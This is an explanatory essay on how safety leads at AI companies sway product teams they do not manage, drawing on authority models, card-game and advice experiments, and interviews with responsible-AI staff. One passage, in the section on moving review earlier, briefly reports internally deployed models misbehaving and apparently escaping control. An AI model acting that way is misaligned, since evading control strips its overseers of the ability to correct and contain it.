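# How safety leads in AI companies influence teams they do not manage

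## Safety leads and the decisions they do not control

A safety lead at an AI company is responsible for the safety of AI systems that other teams build. The lead may test models for dangerous behaviour, draft the rules on what a model should refuse, or review a product before the company sells it. The engineers who train the model and the managers who prepare its launch report to someone else, who sets their goals, assesses their work and has a say in their pay. These engineers and managers do not have to make the changes the safety lead asks for.

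Specialists in many organisations work under the same condition. In *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), the political scientist Herbert Simon gave the example of a city training officer who oversees training in the police department but commands no one there. If the training officer and the police chief disagree, the chief prevails and the training officer's knowledge counts for little. Simon added that officials in such posts commonly complain that they cannot apply sanctions.

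### A problem two weeks before launch

In a hypothetical example, a company plans to release a new AI model in two weeks. Its safety lead finds that the model will help a user break into a computer network if the user splits the request into small, harmless-looking steps. Fixing this would take about five weeks. The safety lead reports to the chief scientist, while the launch team reports to the head of product, who has already promised customers a date. Only the chief executive manages both the chief scientist and the head of product. The safety lead asks for a hold, which is a delay until a safety condition is met. Here the condition is a working fix, so the launch would slip by about three weeks.

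City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relayed an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving its evaluators days, sometimes less than a week, to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called the change reckless. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, through automated tools and tests on nearly final models.

The lead in the example can try to convince the head of product. The lead can also just ask the product team to wait, and count on it to do so because product teams at this company usually do. Or the lead can escalate by taking the disagreement to the chief executive, the only more senior person in this case. How well each option works depends on who has authority over the launch and what kind of authority they have.

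### Line, formal, real and informal authority

Line authority is a manager's right to direct, assess and reward the people who report to them. The head of product has this authority over the launch team, while the safety lead has it over a few testers at most.

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, and real authority is effective control over that decision, whoever holds the right. Aghion and Tirole (1997) drew this distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, using a model in which a boss can overrule a better-informed subordinate but often has good reason not to. They give the example of a company whose shareholders have limited control over the board, while top executives may dominate the board and rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

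Informal authority is a say in decisions that others respect in practice but a superior can withdraw. In *Informal Authority in Organizations*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) assume that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. Anyone below the top therefore decides only as long as the boss keeps to an understanding that no court would enforce.

The launch example comes out differently depending on who may decide and who in fact does:

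| Who may decide on the launch | What happens | Who in fact decides |
|---|---|---|
| Head of product | She studies the test results, thinks the risk small and launches on time | Head of product |
| Head of product | She studies the results, comes to agree with the lead and delays | Head of product, after persuasion |
| Head of product | She has no time to study the results and delays because the lead recommends it | Safety lead |
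| Head of product | She thinks the risk small but delays anyway, because product teams here wait when the safety lead asks | Safety lead, through informal authority |
| Safety lead may block it; only the chief executive may lift the block | The lead blocks the launch and the chief executive lets the block stand | Safety lead, through a veto |
| Safety lead may block it; only the chief executive may lift the block | The chief executive has lifted every earlier block within a day, so the lead does not try and the launch goes ahead | Head of product, with the chief executive behind her |

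The launch slips in four of the six cases. A delay after the lead's objection does not establish whether the lead had any authority. That depends on what the head of product would have done if the argument had failed to convince her. She would have launched if the lead relied on persuasion, but she would still have waited if the lead had informal authority, because she had expected to comply even before she heard the argument.

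Simon defined a subordinate as accepting authority whenever he lets another person's decision guide his behaviour, regardless of what he thinks of the decision's merits. On that definition, authority does not have to follow the organisation chart. Simon gave the example of an accounting department that sets rules for requisitions. An officer elsewhere in the organisation who follows those rules is subject to the department's authority on requisitions, though no accountant is his boss.

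There are limits to what people will accept in this way. Simon (1951), in a passage that Aghion and Tirole quote, called the range within those limits an "area of acceptance". In his account, workers let the boss choose what they do, as long as the choice falls within a given set of actions. Simon was writing about employers and employees, but the idea applies by analogy to colleagues. A product team that will wait three days for a safety lead without argument may refuse to wait three weeks.

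Persuasion has an advantage over authority because a head of product who shares the lead's worry will defend a launch delay to her own team and to customers, while one who merely gives way may not. But persuasion takes time, the lead has to start again with each launch, and the person with the most to lose from the delay judges the argument.

A veto is a hold that the affected team cannot override by itself. In practice, it differs from informal authority when the head of product refuses to wait. If the safety lead has only informal authority, the head of product can launch, and the lead has two weeks to reach the chief executive and win the argument. If the lead has a veto, the launch is on hold unless the head of product persuades the chief executive to lift it. An overworked chief executive who does nothing therefore favours the product team in the first case and the safety lead in the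 second. On the strict premise of Baker and colleagues, even a veto is informal, because the chief executive who granted it can take it back, but it still constrains the head of product, who cannot.

Many safety staff have no formal power to veto decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for handling severe risks from its models, an internal group of safety leaders recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership may approve or reject them. The real authority of such a group depends on how often leadership follows its advice, and why.

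### From training to release

The launch is the last of several decisions about a model, and often someone other than the head of product makes the earlier ones.

Developers first train a model on a very large amount of data (pre-training) and then adjust its behaviour (post-training). OpenAI reports in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it does safety work in both phases and during product development. It says that it aligns the model with human preferences during post-training, then has people deliberately attack it to find weaknesses (red-teaming), and finally adds protections such as monitoring to the product. Between training and release, the company's own employees use the model for practical work, a stage called internal deployment that outsiders rarely see.

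Safety staff can get involved at any of these points, but for a long time they mainly did so at the check before release. In 2023 OpenAI described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with Microsoft. The board approved decisions to deploy models above a certain level of capability, beginning with GPT-4, but not earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model of a certain scale. Staff who worked on fairness often got involved even later. In the older interview studies, teams tended to look into bias after outsiders had reported it.

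Safety review has since moved earlier in the process, at least in what companies publish. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared developers' published safety policies and found that they commonly include a timetable for evaluations, for example during training, before deployment and after deployment. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and also during development for one that could open unprecedented routes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the path into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model may advance to the next stage. These points are review gates, which work may pass only after a safety review.

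One reason for the shift is that a check before release comes too late for some harms. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that such a check does nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or while employees use it. Employees can give a model a lot of access at that stage. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the November post, mentions the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. The concern stopped being hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed two episodes of serious misbehaviour within a week. The public had never had access to the models in either episode, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* pointed out.

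Another reason is that problems are easier to deal with early. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which borrows from aviation and nuclear power, recommends that developers do risk management work before the final training run, because the burden is smallest then. In the launch example, the lead's discovery is disruptive mainly because the company has already promised a date. Four months earlier, the research team would have added the problem to its list of repairs.

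Getting involved earlier also changes whom the safety lead has to persuade. If the chief scientist decides on training runs, a lead who wants to stop one has to ask their own boss. The lead doesn't have to go to the chief executive, but the boss is also responsible for finishing the run on schedule. When a lead objects at launch, their boss has no stake in the product's date but also has no authority over the person the lead needs to persuade.

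### Responsible AI teams and frontier safety teams

The people who do this work fall broadly into two groups, with different worries and different bodies of evidence about them.

Responsible AI teams work on fairness, ethics, misuse and similar issues in a company's AI products. They might ask whether a hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men, or whether a customer can find out why a bank's model refused a loan. Frontier safety teams work on severe risks from the most capable models, often before any product exists. OpenAI tracks an ability under its framework only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existed before, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. In 2025, three areas met these conditions: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI systems' ability to improve AI.

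The border between the two depends partly on how a company chooses to organise itself. In the same update, OpenAI took persuasion and manipulation by models out of the framework, to be handled through rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The flaw in the launch example could fall on either side. It is ordinary misuse if the model gives a novice the help that any textbook would, but it belongs with the severe risks if the model lets that novice break into a well-defended network. In that case, a different team with different rights may take over.

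Academic research has mostly studied the first group. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies that drew on people working in industry, two of them from 2019 and 49 from 2024. Its search terms included "safety" and "red teaming", yet the three tasks studied most often were fairness testing, making models interpretable, and documentation. Earlier studies describe individual advocates who improvised, sometimes starting an informal fairness check after a conversation at the water cooler. Studies from 2023 onwards describe dedicated posts, such as AI ethics specialist or responsible AI engineer, and managers at some companies now consider good documentation when they measure an employee's performance.

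The incidents that reporters wrote about in 2026, and the policies that companies rewrote after them, mostly concern frontier models. The most detailed evidence on who may stop a training run comes from companies describing themselves. The most detailed evidence on how safety staff deal with product teams comes from people who worry about bias and transparency. Some findings about fairness specialists should also apply to frontier safety leads, since both depend on colleagues who don't report to them. Others may not, because a fairness specialist can often point to customers whom a product has already harmed, while a frontier safety lead may be asking for a costly delay to prevent something that has never happened.

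### Which evidence answers which question

Economic models can show when it makes sense for a decision-maker to follow someone else's advice, and laboratory experiments can test whether people do so when real money is at stake, but neither involves an AI company. The main source on daily work inside one is interviews in which safety staff describe what they tried and what they believe succeeded. Of the 161 studies in the review by Deng and colleagues, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so researchers know much more about what practitioners report than about what makes a product team change course. Surveys and reviews can indicate how common a difficulty is, though their results depend on who took part, and only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia.

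Company documents show who has the authority to decide, but finding out who actually decided requires accounts of particular launches and training runs. Those accounts often come from people who left after losing the argument or from companies defending the outcome. Accident inquiries can draw on internal records and witnesses from every side, so they can trace how a warning was passed up through an organisation and where it stopped. However, they begin from a disaster, and organisations where a similar warning got through rarely have an inquiry. Research on other industries, which have employed safety professionals for far longer, can show whether the same difficulties persist once the profession is well established.

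## Models and experiments on deferring to someone you can overrule

The head of product in the launch example may delay the launch without being convinced that she should, either because she has no time to study the test results or because product teams at her company usually wait. Economists have modeled both situations. Aghion and Tirole explain why a boss who knows too little follows advice, and Baker and colleagues explain why a boss who knows enough to disagree may still not overrule it.

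### Following advice for lack of anything better

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior has the formal authority to choose a project, and a subordinate looks for a good one. At least three projects are available, and they all look alike at first. Each would bring the superior a profit or a loss, and the subordinate a private benefit, such as better career prospects, or a private cost. For each person, at least one project is so bad that doing nothing is better than choosing at random.

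Both then investigate. The superior learns every project's payoff with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate learns the payoffs with probability e. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, though each further increase takes more effort than the last. The subordinate then makes a recommendation and the superior decides.

A superior who has learned the payoffs picks the project that suits her best, whatever the subordinate recommends. A superior who has learned nothing approves the subordinate's recommendation, because on average it is good for her too. The subordinate therefore has real authority when he has learned the payoffs (probability e) and she has learned nothing (probability 1 − E), so the probability of real authority is (1 − E)e.

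For a subordinate with e = 0.7, the possible outcomes have these probabilities:

| Who has learned the payoffs | What the superior does | Attentive superior (E = 0.6) | Busy superior (E = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Picks her own favourite | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Only the superior | Picks her own favourite | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Only the subordinate | Approves the subordinate's favourite | 0.28 | 0.56 |
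| Neither | Chooses no project | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The subordinate is equally well informed in both columns, yet he has real authority twice as often under the busy superior.

Holding e at 0.7 is a simplification. The subordinate's work benefits him mainly when the superior has learned nothing, so he works less when he expects her to investigate. If the burden of his effort rises with its square, his e is proportional to 1 − E. A subordinate who reaches 0.7 under the busy superior then reaches only 0.35 under the attentive one, and his real authority under her is 0.14 instead of 0.28. Similarly, a safety lead who expects the chief executive to form her own view of every risk has less reason to spend three weeks on a difficult test.

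The superior also adjusts how much she investigates. In Aghion and Tirole's model, α is the share of her best possible profit that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite project, and e is the probability that the subordinate learns the projects' payoffs. The value to her of investigating is proportional to 1 − αe. If e is 0.7, that is 0.37 when α is 0.9 and 0.86 when α is 0.2, so she gains more than twice as much from checking on a subordinate whose wishes differ from hers. A trusted subordinate gets real authority partly because his boss investigates less.

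The model assumes that the option the subordinate prefers is, on average, good for the superior. A safety lead's hold may not meet this condition. An executive who knows little about an AI model will defer to the lead only if she already thinks the lead's advice is worth having. If she believes that the lead's holds usually do the company more harm than good, she will ignore them however little she knows.

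A superior can also give a decision away entirely. The subordinate then works harder, since nobody can overrule him, but she loses control. Aghion and Tirole conclude that superiors will tend to hand over decisions that matter little to them and a lot to the subordinate, and decisions on which they trust him. They point out that companies have usually kept decisions about long-term investments, image and strategy at the top while leaving purchasing and manufacturing to the divisions. Launching a flagship AI model seems much closer to strategy than to purchasing. Under Aghion and Tirole's model, a chief executive therefore has little reason to grant a safety lead an irrevocable veto over the launch, though she might well let the lead decide which tests to run on the AI model.

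Formal authority can also discourage people from sharing information. In the basic version of the model, a subordinate who knows something that would make his superior's investigation easier tells her only if her favourite project would give him more than a share e of what his own would. This is relevant to safety leads who have a veto, because they can overrule the engineering team. By analogy, a team with e = 0.7 would help the lead investigate only if it expected to get more than 70 percent of what it wants when the lead decides. Where the two sides want very different things, a lead with a veto may hear less from engineers than a lead without one.

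### Who gains when the boss is busy

Anything that makes it harder for a boss to investigate lowers E. Overload does this, because a boss with many subordinates has less attention for each. Aghion and Tirole show that some overload is in the company's interest. Subordinates have no reason to believe a promise not to interfere from a boss who has time to do so, but they put in more effort when they believe she is too busy.

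Urgency leads the superior to check less. In a version of the model where she can start to investigate only after the proposal arrives, each day of checking loses a day of the new product's profit. If the product will soon be obsolete, she checks briefly or not at all. Aghion and Tirole add, without working it out formally, that a subordinate whose project doesn't suit the superior may be tempted to submit it late, and that she may come to treat lateness as a warning sign. A product team that asks for approval a few days before an announced launch gets less scrutiny because checking could delay the launch, even if the team didn't time the request to avoid scrutiny.

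It is less clear whether having a busy boss helps the safety lead. The subordinate in the model has no rival, so a boss who has learned nothing herself has only one recommendation to follow. In a dispute over a launch she has two, because the engineering team wants to go ahead and the lead wants to wait. An overloaded boss is more likely to rely on someone's recommendation, but it may be the engineering team's rather than the lead's.

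Extending the model to two rivals is an inference that Aghion and Tirole do not prove. In this example, the lead has a 0.7 chance of understanding the problem, and the engineering team always argues for launching. An attentive executive studies the matter with probability E = 0.6, and when she has not studied it, she sides with the lead half the time. The lead then prevails over the engineers through real authority with probability 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14. If overload cuts E to 0.2 and she still sides with the lead half the time, this doubles to 0.28. But an overloaded executive may prefer to keep the announced launch date because that requires no new decision. If she sides with the lead only one time in five, the probability is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 0.11. In that case, the lead has lost influence to the engineering team, even though subordinates as a group have gained it.

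As with a veto, much depends on what happens if the executive does nothing. Her experience with each adviser also matters. An executive who has often regretted ignoring the lead may side with the lead more readily when short of time, because she has a rule of thumb she can use.

The number of people who can block a project also matters. Aghion and Tirole briefly discuss a subordinate with several superiors who want different things. If each superior has a veto, their disagreement may make it more likely that one of them will block a project. If they decide together, the subordinate may be able to play them off against each other. So a lead who needs only one of three senior people to stop a launch is in a better position than one who has to persuade all three, and an engineering team will prefer a rule that all three must agree to stop it.

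### The price of a promise

In this model, a boss who has learned the payoffs chooses the option she prefers, so the model does not fit the head of product who has studied the results and still waits. Aghion and Tirole mention one exception, in which a superior who deals with many subordinates over time may let smaller disagreements go because she wants a reputation for intervening only when the matter is important to her.

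Baker and colleagues build their model around such restraint. They describe decision rights below the top of an organisation as "loaned, not owned". In one version, the boss promises to approve whatever her subordinate recommends, because he will search harder for good projects if he trusts her. She can see what she would gain or lose from each project before she approves it. Eventually he recommends one that would lose her money, and she has to either accept the loss or break her promise.

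Call the loss L. If she overrules him, she saves L once. He then stops trusting her and puts less into his work, which costs her an amount G in every later period. At an interest rate of r per period, those future losses are worth

G/(1 + r) + G/(1 + r)² + G/(1 + r)³ + … = G/r

today. She keeps her promise if G/r is greater than L, which is the same as G > rL.

Baker and colleagues wrote about projects a subordinate wants to start, but their condition can be adapted to work a safety lead wants to stop. L is then what the executive expects to lose by honouring a hold, minus any harm to the company she believes the hold will prevent. G is what she gains each period from a safety function that trusts her, which might include problems that engineers and testers report early, avoided incidents, and specialists who stay instead of moving to a competitor.

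Suppose G is $2 million a quarter. At r = 5 percent a quarter, the executive will honour holds that cost up to $40 million. At r = 20 percent, the limit falls to $10 million. If each week of delay costs the company $5 million, these limits are eight weeks and two weeks. The three-week hold in the launch example would cost $15 million, so the executive would honour it at the 5 percent rate but not at 20 percent.

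The rate r can be as high as 20 percent a quarter because it covers the chance that the relationship will end as well as interest. If interest is 2 percent a quarter and there is a 15 percent chance each quarter that the executive or the lead will leave, or that a reorganisation will separate them, the combined rate is 20 percent, because 1.02/0.85 = 1.2. With a 3 percent chance of separation, it is about 5 percent. In this example, frequent reorganisations that raise the chance from 3 to 15 percent cut the largest hold executives will honour by about three quarters, even if nobody's views on safety change.

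The main prediction is that lent authority fails when a hold is costly. A lead who has won twenty small holds may lose the first large one, and the earlier wins would have given no reason to expect a different result. Aghion and Tirole's remark about reputation leads to the same prediction, since the superior they describe gives way on small matters and steps in on large ones.

Costly holds may often concern the worst dangers, and the executive should then be more willing to honour them if she accepts the lead's estimate of the danger. L is a net figure, so it shrinks as the harm she expects to avoid grows. The promise matters when she doubts the estimate. A lead can therefore work on both the executive's view of the danger and the value she places on being able to trust the safety staff in future.

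G is also much harder to see than L. The head of sales can tell the executive what three weeks' delay will cost, but nobody can tell her how much she will lose when testers stop giving warnings. And G exists only if people react when she breaks her word. If a lead is overruled and carries on as before, the executive loses nothing by overruling them again. The model gives safety staff a practical reason to tell executives in advance how they would respond, though a threat to work less carefully on safety would hurt the public as well as the boss.

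Companies can make overruling harder in other ways. Aghion and Tirole describe a middle course in which a subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can reverse the decision only at some loss to herself, so she steps in only when a lot is at stake. A safety lead, for example, might be able to impose a hold that takes effect at once and that the chief executive can lift only by explaining herself in writing, perhaps to a board committee. If lifting the hold costs her the equivalent of C dollars, she will honour it as long as L is less than G/r + C. With G/r at $10 million, a C of $6 million would be enough to preserve the three-week hold.

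### False alarms and the lead's own record

In another version of Baker and colleagues' model, the boss learns what a project will bring her only after she has decided on it. The subordinate can therefore recommend projects that suit him but lose her money. She keeps approving his recommendations only as long as his past ones have turned out well.

An executive who cannot assess a technical risk is in a similar position with a safety lead. The lead is tempted to ask for too many holds. If a model causes harm after the lead has cleared it, people will blame the lead, but the product team bears most of the cost of an unnecessary delay. A lead who sees a small chance of trouble may therefore ask for a hold they would not think worthwhile if they had to pay for the delay themselves.

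Suppose a hold costs $15 million and a justified one saves the company $40 million. The executive should follow the lead's advice if she thinks the hold has more than a 37.5 percent chance (15/40) of being justified. If three of the lead's last five holds proved justified, she has reason to agree to the next one. But each unjustified hold reduces the lead's influence over later ones. If only one of the last four proved justified, the executive will stop deferring and may reject a hold that is badly needed.

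A lead who values that future influence will keep quiet about minor worries or report them without asking for a delay. The condition mirrors the executive's. The lead must gain less from an unjustified hold today than the present value of the influence it puts at risk. A lead who plans to leave next year has less to lose, and so does one who expects the executive to overrule any large hold, because little influence is left to protect.

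In Baker and colleagues' model, the boss eventually learns what each project brought her, but an executive often doesn't learn whether a hold was necessary. If the company delays the launch and fixes the flaw, no incident follows, and none would have followed if the flaw had been harmless. The head of product can then call the hold a false alarm and the safety lead can call it a success, each with some justification. Launching with a harmful flaw is a much easier mistake to see, because an incident follows.

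The lead can address this by making the hold testable. In the launch example, the lead could write down, before the delay begins, which networks they expect the model to help a user break into. Outside testers could then try the unrepaired version in a closed environment while the engineers work on the fix. If the testers can't break in, the lead loses some credibility, but a record that includes admitted mistakes is more useful to an executive than one that nobody can check.

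### What players did with the right to decide

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2012) turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a computer game that people played for money. Across all versions of the experiment, 504 people took part, most of them students in Zurich. Fehr and colleagues published the final version of the paper in the *American Economic Review* in 2013 and have since made their data public.

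Each pair of players saw 36 cards. One lay face up and paid both players 10 points. Among the 35 face-down cards, one paid the first player 40 points, another paid the second player 40, and the rest paid nothing. The first player started with the right to choose a card but could give that right to the second. Each player then secretly chose a probability, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of five, of learning what all the cards paid. Certainty cost 25 points, and a 50 percent chance cost about 6. The player without the right to choose then recommended a card to the other, who made the choice. In the main versions, players did this ten times, with a new randomly chosen partner each time.

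The model's central mechanism worked almost perfectly. First players who kept the right to choose but did not learn the payoffs followed their partner's recommendation 94 percent of the time. When they did learn the payoffs, they always took their own favourite card. However, they gave up little by following advice in this game, because an informed partner's favourite card always gave them at least 20 points, twice as much as the safe card. A safety lead who recommends a hold, by contrast, is asking the executive to give something up.

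The experiment also left out most of what interested Baker and colleagues, because players who could expect a different partner in the next round had little reason to hold back for the sake of a future relationship. Informed players always took their own favourite in these one-off dealings, but this result does not show whether executives keep promises to people they will see again next week.

Players gave up control less often than the model predicted. In two versions of the game, the partner's favourite card paid the first player 35 points, so the first player lost little by giving the partner the right to choose, and doing so made the partner search harder. A player who cared only about money should always have given up the right. First players did so in only 35.5 percent of rounds in one version and 42.7 percent in the other, although those who did earned about 30 and 45 percent more,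 respectively. Practice helped only a little. In a 50-round version with a larger reward for giving up the right, players still did so in only 56.5 percent of the last 25 rounds.

Fehr and colleagues attribute much of this to a dislike of being overruled. Players who had given up control, learned the payoffs and then watched their partner choose differently were less likely to give up control in the next round. Players gave up control 67.1 percent of the time in a version where doing so meant they could neither search nor recommend a card, which left their partner nothing to overrule. The rate was 41.3 percent in a comparable version where overruling was possible. Fehr and colleagues favour regret as the explanation, since a player who has seen the best card and lost it knows what keeping control would have earned.

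Players with the right to choose searched harder than the model predicts. Those without it chose zero effort in 28.5 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the version and the player's role, even though a 5 percent chance of learning the payoffs cost only 0.06 points. Both patterns reduced subordinates' real authority. In the version where interests clashed most for both players, the formula (1 − E)e gives subordinates real authority in about 11 percent of rounds with the predicted efforts, and about 5 percent with the average efforts people chose.

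If AI companies resemble the game in this respect, executives will keep decisions they would do better to hand over, and some safety staff who expect to be overruled will stop looking for problems even when looking takes little effort. The prediction about executives has some support beyond the original experiment. Dessein and Holden (2021) cite Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) as evidence that many people value the right to decide for its own sake. Two of the three researchers on the 2014 paper also worked on the original study, so it is not a fully independent replication.

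### Power and the weight of advice

Unlike the players in the card game, who knew when they had learned nothing, an executive may think she understands a risk when she doesn't. Experiments on advice suggest that feeling powerful makes this more likely.

In *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012) asked 107 students to guess the weights of three people from photographs, with a dollar for each guess within ten pounds. The students then wrote a few sentences about a time when they had power over someone, a time when someone had power over them, or a trip to the supermarket. Afterward they guessed again with another person's estimate in front of them. These estimates were within 5 percent of the true weights. Students who had written about having power ignored the advice completely in 65.6 percent of their guesses, compared with 34.2 percent for the supermarket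 group and 25.7 percent for students who had written about someone else's power over them.

In a later experiment with 199 students, some learned that their adviser had been among the best 5 percent in an earlier session, and others that the adviser had been average. Students who felt powerless after the writing task ignored the top adviser in 6.7 percent of guesses and the average one in 31 percent. Those who felt powerful ignored both advisers more than half the time and at about the same rate, which was 56 percent for the top adviser. They also reported feeling more competitive when they had a top adviser. In a final experiment, Tost and colleagues made powerful participants feel cooperative towards their advisers, and these participants did give experts more weight than novices.

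These numbers warrant caution. Uri, Joe and Leif (2023), who write the blog Data Colada, presented evidence of data tampering in four retracted papers that Gino co-wrote. Gino has sued them and Harvard University. The advice study is not one of the four. Many Co-Authors, a project that asked Gino's 143 co-authors where the data in their joint papers came from, publishes their answers without vetting them, so the answers alone cannot show whether a study's data are sound. The same caution applies to *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, in which Tost, Gino and Larrick report that formal leaders who feel powerful dominate discussion, so their teams communicate less and perform worse.

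Research without Gino has found a similar pattern. In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (2011), See, Morrison and colleagues surveyed working professionals, who rated their own power and confidence, and coworkers, who rated how readily those professionals took advice. Professionals with more power took less advice. The survey is closer to company life than guesses about photographs are, but it doesn't show whether power makes people take less advice or people who ignore advice are more likely to get promoted. See, Morrison and colleagues also ran two experiments in which they varied participants' power, and again found that more power reduced advice taking. In one of the experiments, participants with more power also made less accurate final judgments.

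In the card game, decision-makers who had learned nothing nearly always did as their partners recommended. The students with the photographs probably deferred less because they had already made guesses of their own. So in Aghion and Tirole's formula, the superior's confidence may matter more than her knowledge. Suppose a chief executive has a 0.2 chance of understanding a risk but a 0.6 chance of believing that she does. A lead with e = 0.7 then has real authority with probability 0.28, not 0.56, and the executive bases many of her decisions on a guess.

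These findings suggest that a lead should bring the evidence to the executive before she has taken a position. If the finding on cooperation holds up, it also suggests presenting the evidence as help with a decision that is hers to make. An expert who sets out to prove the boss wrong may provoke the competitive reaction that Tost and colleagues describe.

### Harm to outsiders, and other things the models leave out

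The superior in both models cares about her own payoff. Aghion and Tirole consider harm to third parties only in a passage on liability. They report a legal view that a superior with the power to intervene should answer for damage the subordinate cannot pay for. They also report a growing opinion among specialists that courts should consider who had real authority. On that view, directors should be more liable if they are involved in fewer activities. The rule makes sense as a guide to what a director could have known, but it also gives an executive a legal reason to stay too busy to study the risks.

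Harm to outsiders can change the result of the promise calculation. Suppose the same $15 million hold would prevent $30 million of expected harm, nearly all of it to people outside the company. The hold is clearly worthwhile for everyone taken together. If the company would have to bear 10 percent of the harm, the executive subtracts $3 million and sees a net cost of $12 million, which is above the impatient executive's limit of $10 million, so she overrules the lead. If the company would have to bear 20 percent, the net cost is $9 million and she honours the hold.

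Courts, regulators and journalists affect that percentage. A fine or a lawsuit makes the company pay for some of the damage, and a newspaper story can drive away customers even when no law applies. All three can therefore strengthen a safety lead's informal authority without talking to the lead. Press coverage also affects the other side of the calculation, because staff who read that their company has overruled a safety hold may change how much they trust its executives.

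The models also put one person at the top who answers to nobody. A chief executive has a board that can question her, and major investors and customers may have views about a launch. Their pressure can make it harder for her to lift a hold, but it can just as easily make it harder to keep one, for example when the board is worried about a competitor's release date.

Both models also leave out disasters large enough to end the relationship or the company, or to do much wider damage. The promise calculation treats losses as amounts of money that an executive can compare across quarters. For the severe risks that frontier safety teams work on, neither the lead nor the executive may have a defensible figure for the probability of harm, in which case a dispute about L becomes a dispute about whose guess to use.

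Students playing for about 35 Swiss francs differ from executives with careers and fortunes at stake. An executive can consult more people and has more practice at delegating, which might make her better than the students at giving up control. But she has also had real power for years, whereas the students in the advice experiments had only written a few sentences about it. Dessein and Holden mention a survey of 100,000 IBM employees in 50 countries that found large differences in attitudes to hierarchy, so results from Zurich and from American universities may not hold everywhere.

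The games are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size. Fehr and colleagues found that players mostly responded to changes in payoffs in the direction the model predicts, even where the exact numbers were wrong. It seems reasonable to expect that executives, too, will rely more on advisers when they know they lack information, but the experiments give much less reason to expect them to do so 94 percent of the time. None of these experiments tested the prediction about costly holds, which would require a decision-maker to give up money, round after round, to honour the same adviser's requests to wait.

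## Interviews with ethics and safety staff on winning over product teams

Responsible AI staff in technology companies regularly ask the same colleagues for changes that take time or money. The experiments did not cover this situation. Two interview studies, both mainly about fairness and similar issues, describe how these staff get product teams to agree and where they fail.

### Who took part

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly at companies with between 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. Sanna Ali, the lead author, held all the interviews over video, for 30 to 70 minutes each. Twenty-one of the interviewees worked or had worked on responsible AI, according to *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), an article from Stanford HAI, the university institute that helped fund the study.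 The other four worked in machine learning without that focus, and Ali interviewed them to hear from the kind of colleague ethics staff try to persuade.

The researchers spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022, listed 85 professionals, then found more through referrals and LinkedIn's recommendations. They contacted over 150 people, and fewer than one in six took part. Many of the others cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four participants refused to let Ali record them.

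Ali and colleagues first looked through the interviews for problems in how the companies were run. They then analyzed the interviews again using a concept from sociology called decoupling, a gap between a company's official policy and what its employees do, or between what they do and the results the company says it wants. Because participants knew the study was about barriers, it is a better guide to the kinds of obstacles staff meet than to how often they overcome them.

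For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 professionals working on AI ethics at eight companies between February and July 2023. They wanted to know whether the jobs companies created to put ethical principles into practice changed their products. They found that these staff had little conventional power, seized opportunities as they came up, and tried to build reusable tools and processes.

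Neither study compared products before and after a request, so the evidence that a tactic worked usually comes from the person who used it. Both groups of researchers also recruited from the same small profession at nearly the same time. Some people may have taken part in both studies, and findings that agree are not fully independent.

### Why friendly teams don't act

Most of the ethics staff in Ali's study found product teams agreeable. Kate (a pseudonym), a doctoral student who had worked in several companies, said everyone told her they were happy to help. But the teams did not act on many recommendations, for reasons that had little to do with hostility.

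Product teams organise their work around launches. Product managers control the money and the schedule, and senior leaders set launch dates partly to beat what investors expect. Sam, who had left a large technology company for a non-profit, said nobody opposed her suggestions, but teams told her they had no time for them before launch. Teams also tended to ask for advice late, for example after they had trained a model. Staff had better experiences when they joined while a product was still an idea, since they could then change its direction without delaying it. Gabriel, who had a background in philosophy, thought early involvement would remove most of the anger at ethics reviews, and asked why teams came to ethics staff so late. Teams probably wait partly because, under pressure to launch, they gain little by inviting someone who may find extra work for them.

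Companies also guide their teams with a "North Star" metric, a figure such as monthly users that all teams are meant to raise together, and employees' promotions can depend on how much they contribute to it. Some product teams assumed that any change to make a model fairer would make it less accurate or reduce revenue. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, often encountered this fear but said the changes did not make models worse in practice. Fairness is also hard to turn into a target. When staff recommended a toolkit for measuring it, engineers asked whether they needed to reach 80 percent or 85 percent, and often neither the law nor research provided a threshold. Some staff spent their time devising measures instead of fixing problems.

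The third obstacle in Ali's study is frequent reorganisation. James, a doctoral student, had three bosses during a three-month internship. He couldn't find out what earlier colleagues had learned, which made it harder to avoid repeating their projects. Ali and colleagues say reorganisations could also break up the relationships with product teams that ethics staff rely on. The point about relationships is partly an inference, because James mainly described lost knowledge. An intern's case may also be extreme.

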